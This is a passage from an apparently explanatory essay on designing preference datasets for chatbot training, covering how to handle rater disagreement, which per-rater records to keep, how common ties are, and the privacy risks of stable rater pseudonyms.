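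For questions of fact, developers could show raters the evidence and ask again. Suppose that after reading the dispatch records, 30 of the 40 people in the small bloc change their answer to the ambulance question, while the split on closing the street stays close to 60–40. The developer would then train on a 90–10 split for the first question and keep the disagreement on the second. Some people may oppose the closure only because they think it delays ambulances, so developers should show them the records before asking about the policy.

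This approach relies on someone to choose the evidence and decide which questions have a factual answer, and that person can be biased or wrong. Official records can be wrong too. Developers should therefore keep the dissenting labels even when they train the chatbot to give one answer. If new evidence supports the ten people who didn't change their minds, developers can find their labels and correct the training data.

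### What a dataset should record

Each of these methods needs information that ordinary preference datasets often lack. The table lists the main records, what each makes possible and what each can reveal about raters.

| Record | What it makes possible | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own rating | Soft labels, and a check on whether a panel split | An unusual opinion |
| A stable pseudonym for each rater | Viewpoint estimates, personalized rewards and repeat tests | A linked history of someone's opinions, and often their politics |
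| The time of each rating | Checks for herding and for changes of mind | When someone was active |
| Everything the rater saw, with its position and displayed score | A way to tell silence from not having seen an item | What someone read but chose not to rate |
| Ties, and "both are bad" | A way to tell indifference from an even split | Little beyond the rating itself |

Ties can be very common. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* looked at 21,978 cases in which one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were tied in 71.0% of cases. The AI note's modest lead comes from the other 29.0%, where it was rated higher in 54.4% of cases. A three-point rating scale produces many ties, but a forced choice would have hidden most of this indifference.

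Asking raters whether each response is acceptable and whether it is good would also provide the two anchors that Fang and colleagues need. These questions might add little time, since raters will have already read both responses.

Stable pseudonyms are probably the most useful of these records and also the riskiest. Ratings can identify a person even after names are removed. Anyone who learns from a screenshot or a public remark that a person rated a particular note at a particular minute could find the matching pseudonym and then read every other rating under it. Background details increase the risk. The 1,391 PRISM participants that *PEBS* used come from 75 countries, an average of fewer than 19 per country, so a country combined with an age group and a religion could easily identify one person.

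Developers can reduce the risk, but each protection limits what researchers can learn or check. Replacing exact times with the order of ratings preserves most of the evidence about herding but loses how long people waited between ratings. Giving raters a new pseudonym for each topic limits what an outsider can link, but it also prevents anyone from learning a rater's viewpoint on one topic and using it on another. Splitting each person's 19 comparisons among four pseudonyms would leave about five each, too few to estimate much. Developers could also keep the individual ratings private and let approved researchers run analyses on them. That protects raters better than publication does, but it would rule out the open checking outsiders have done with Community Notes.
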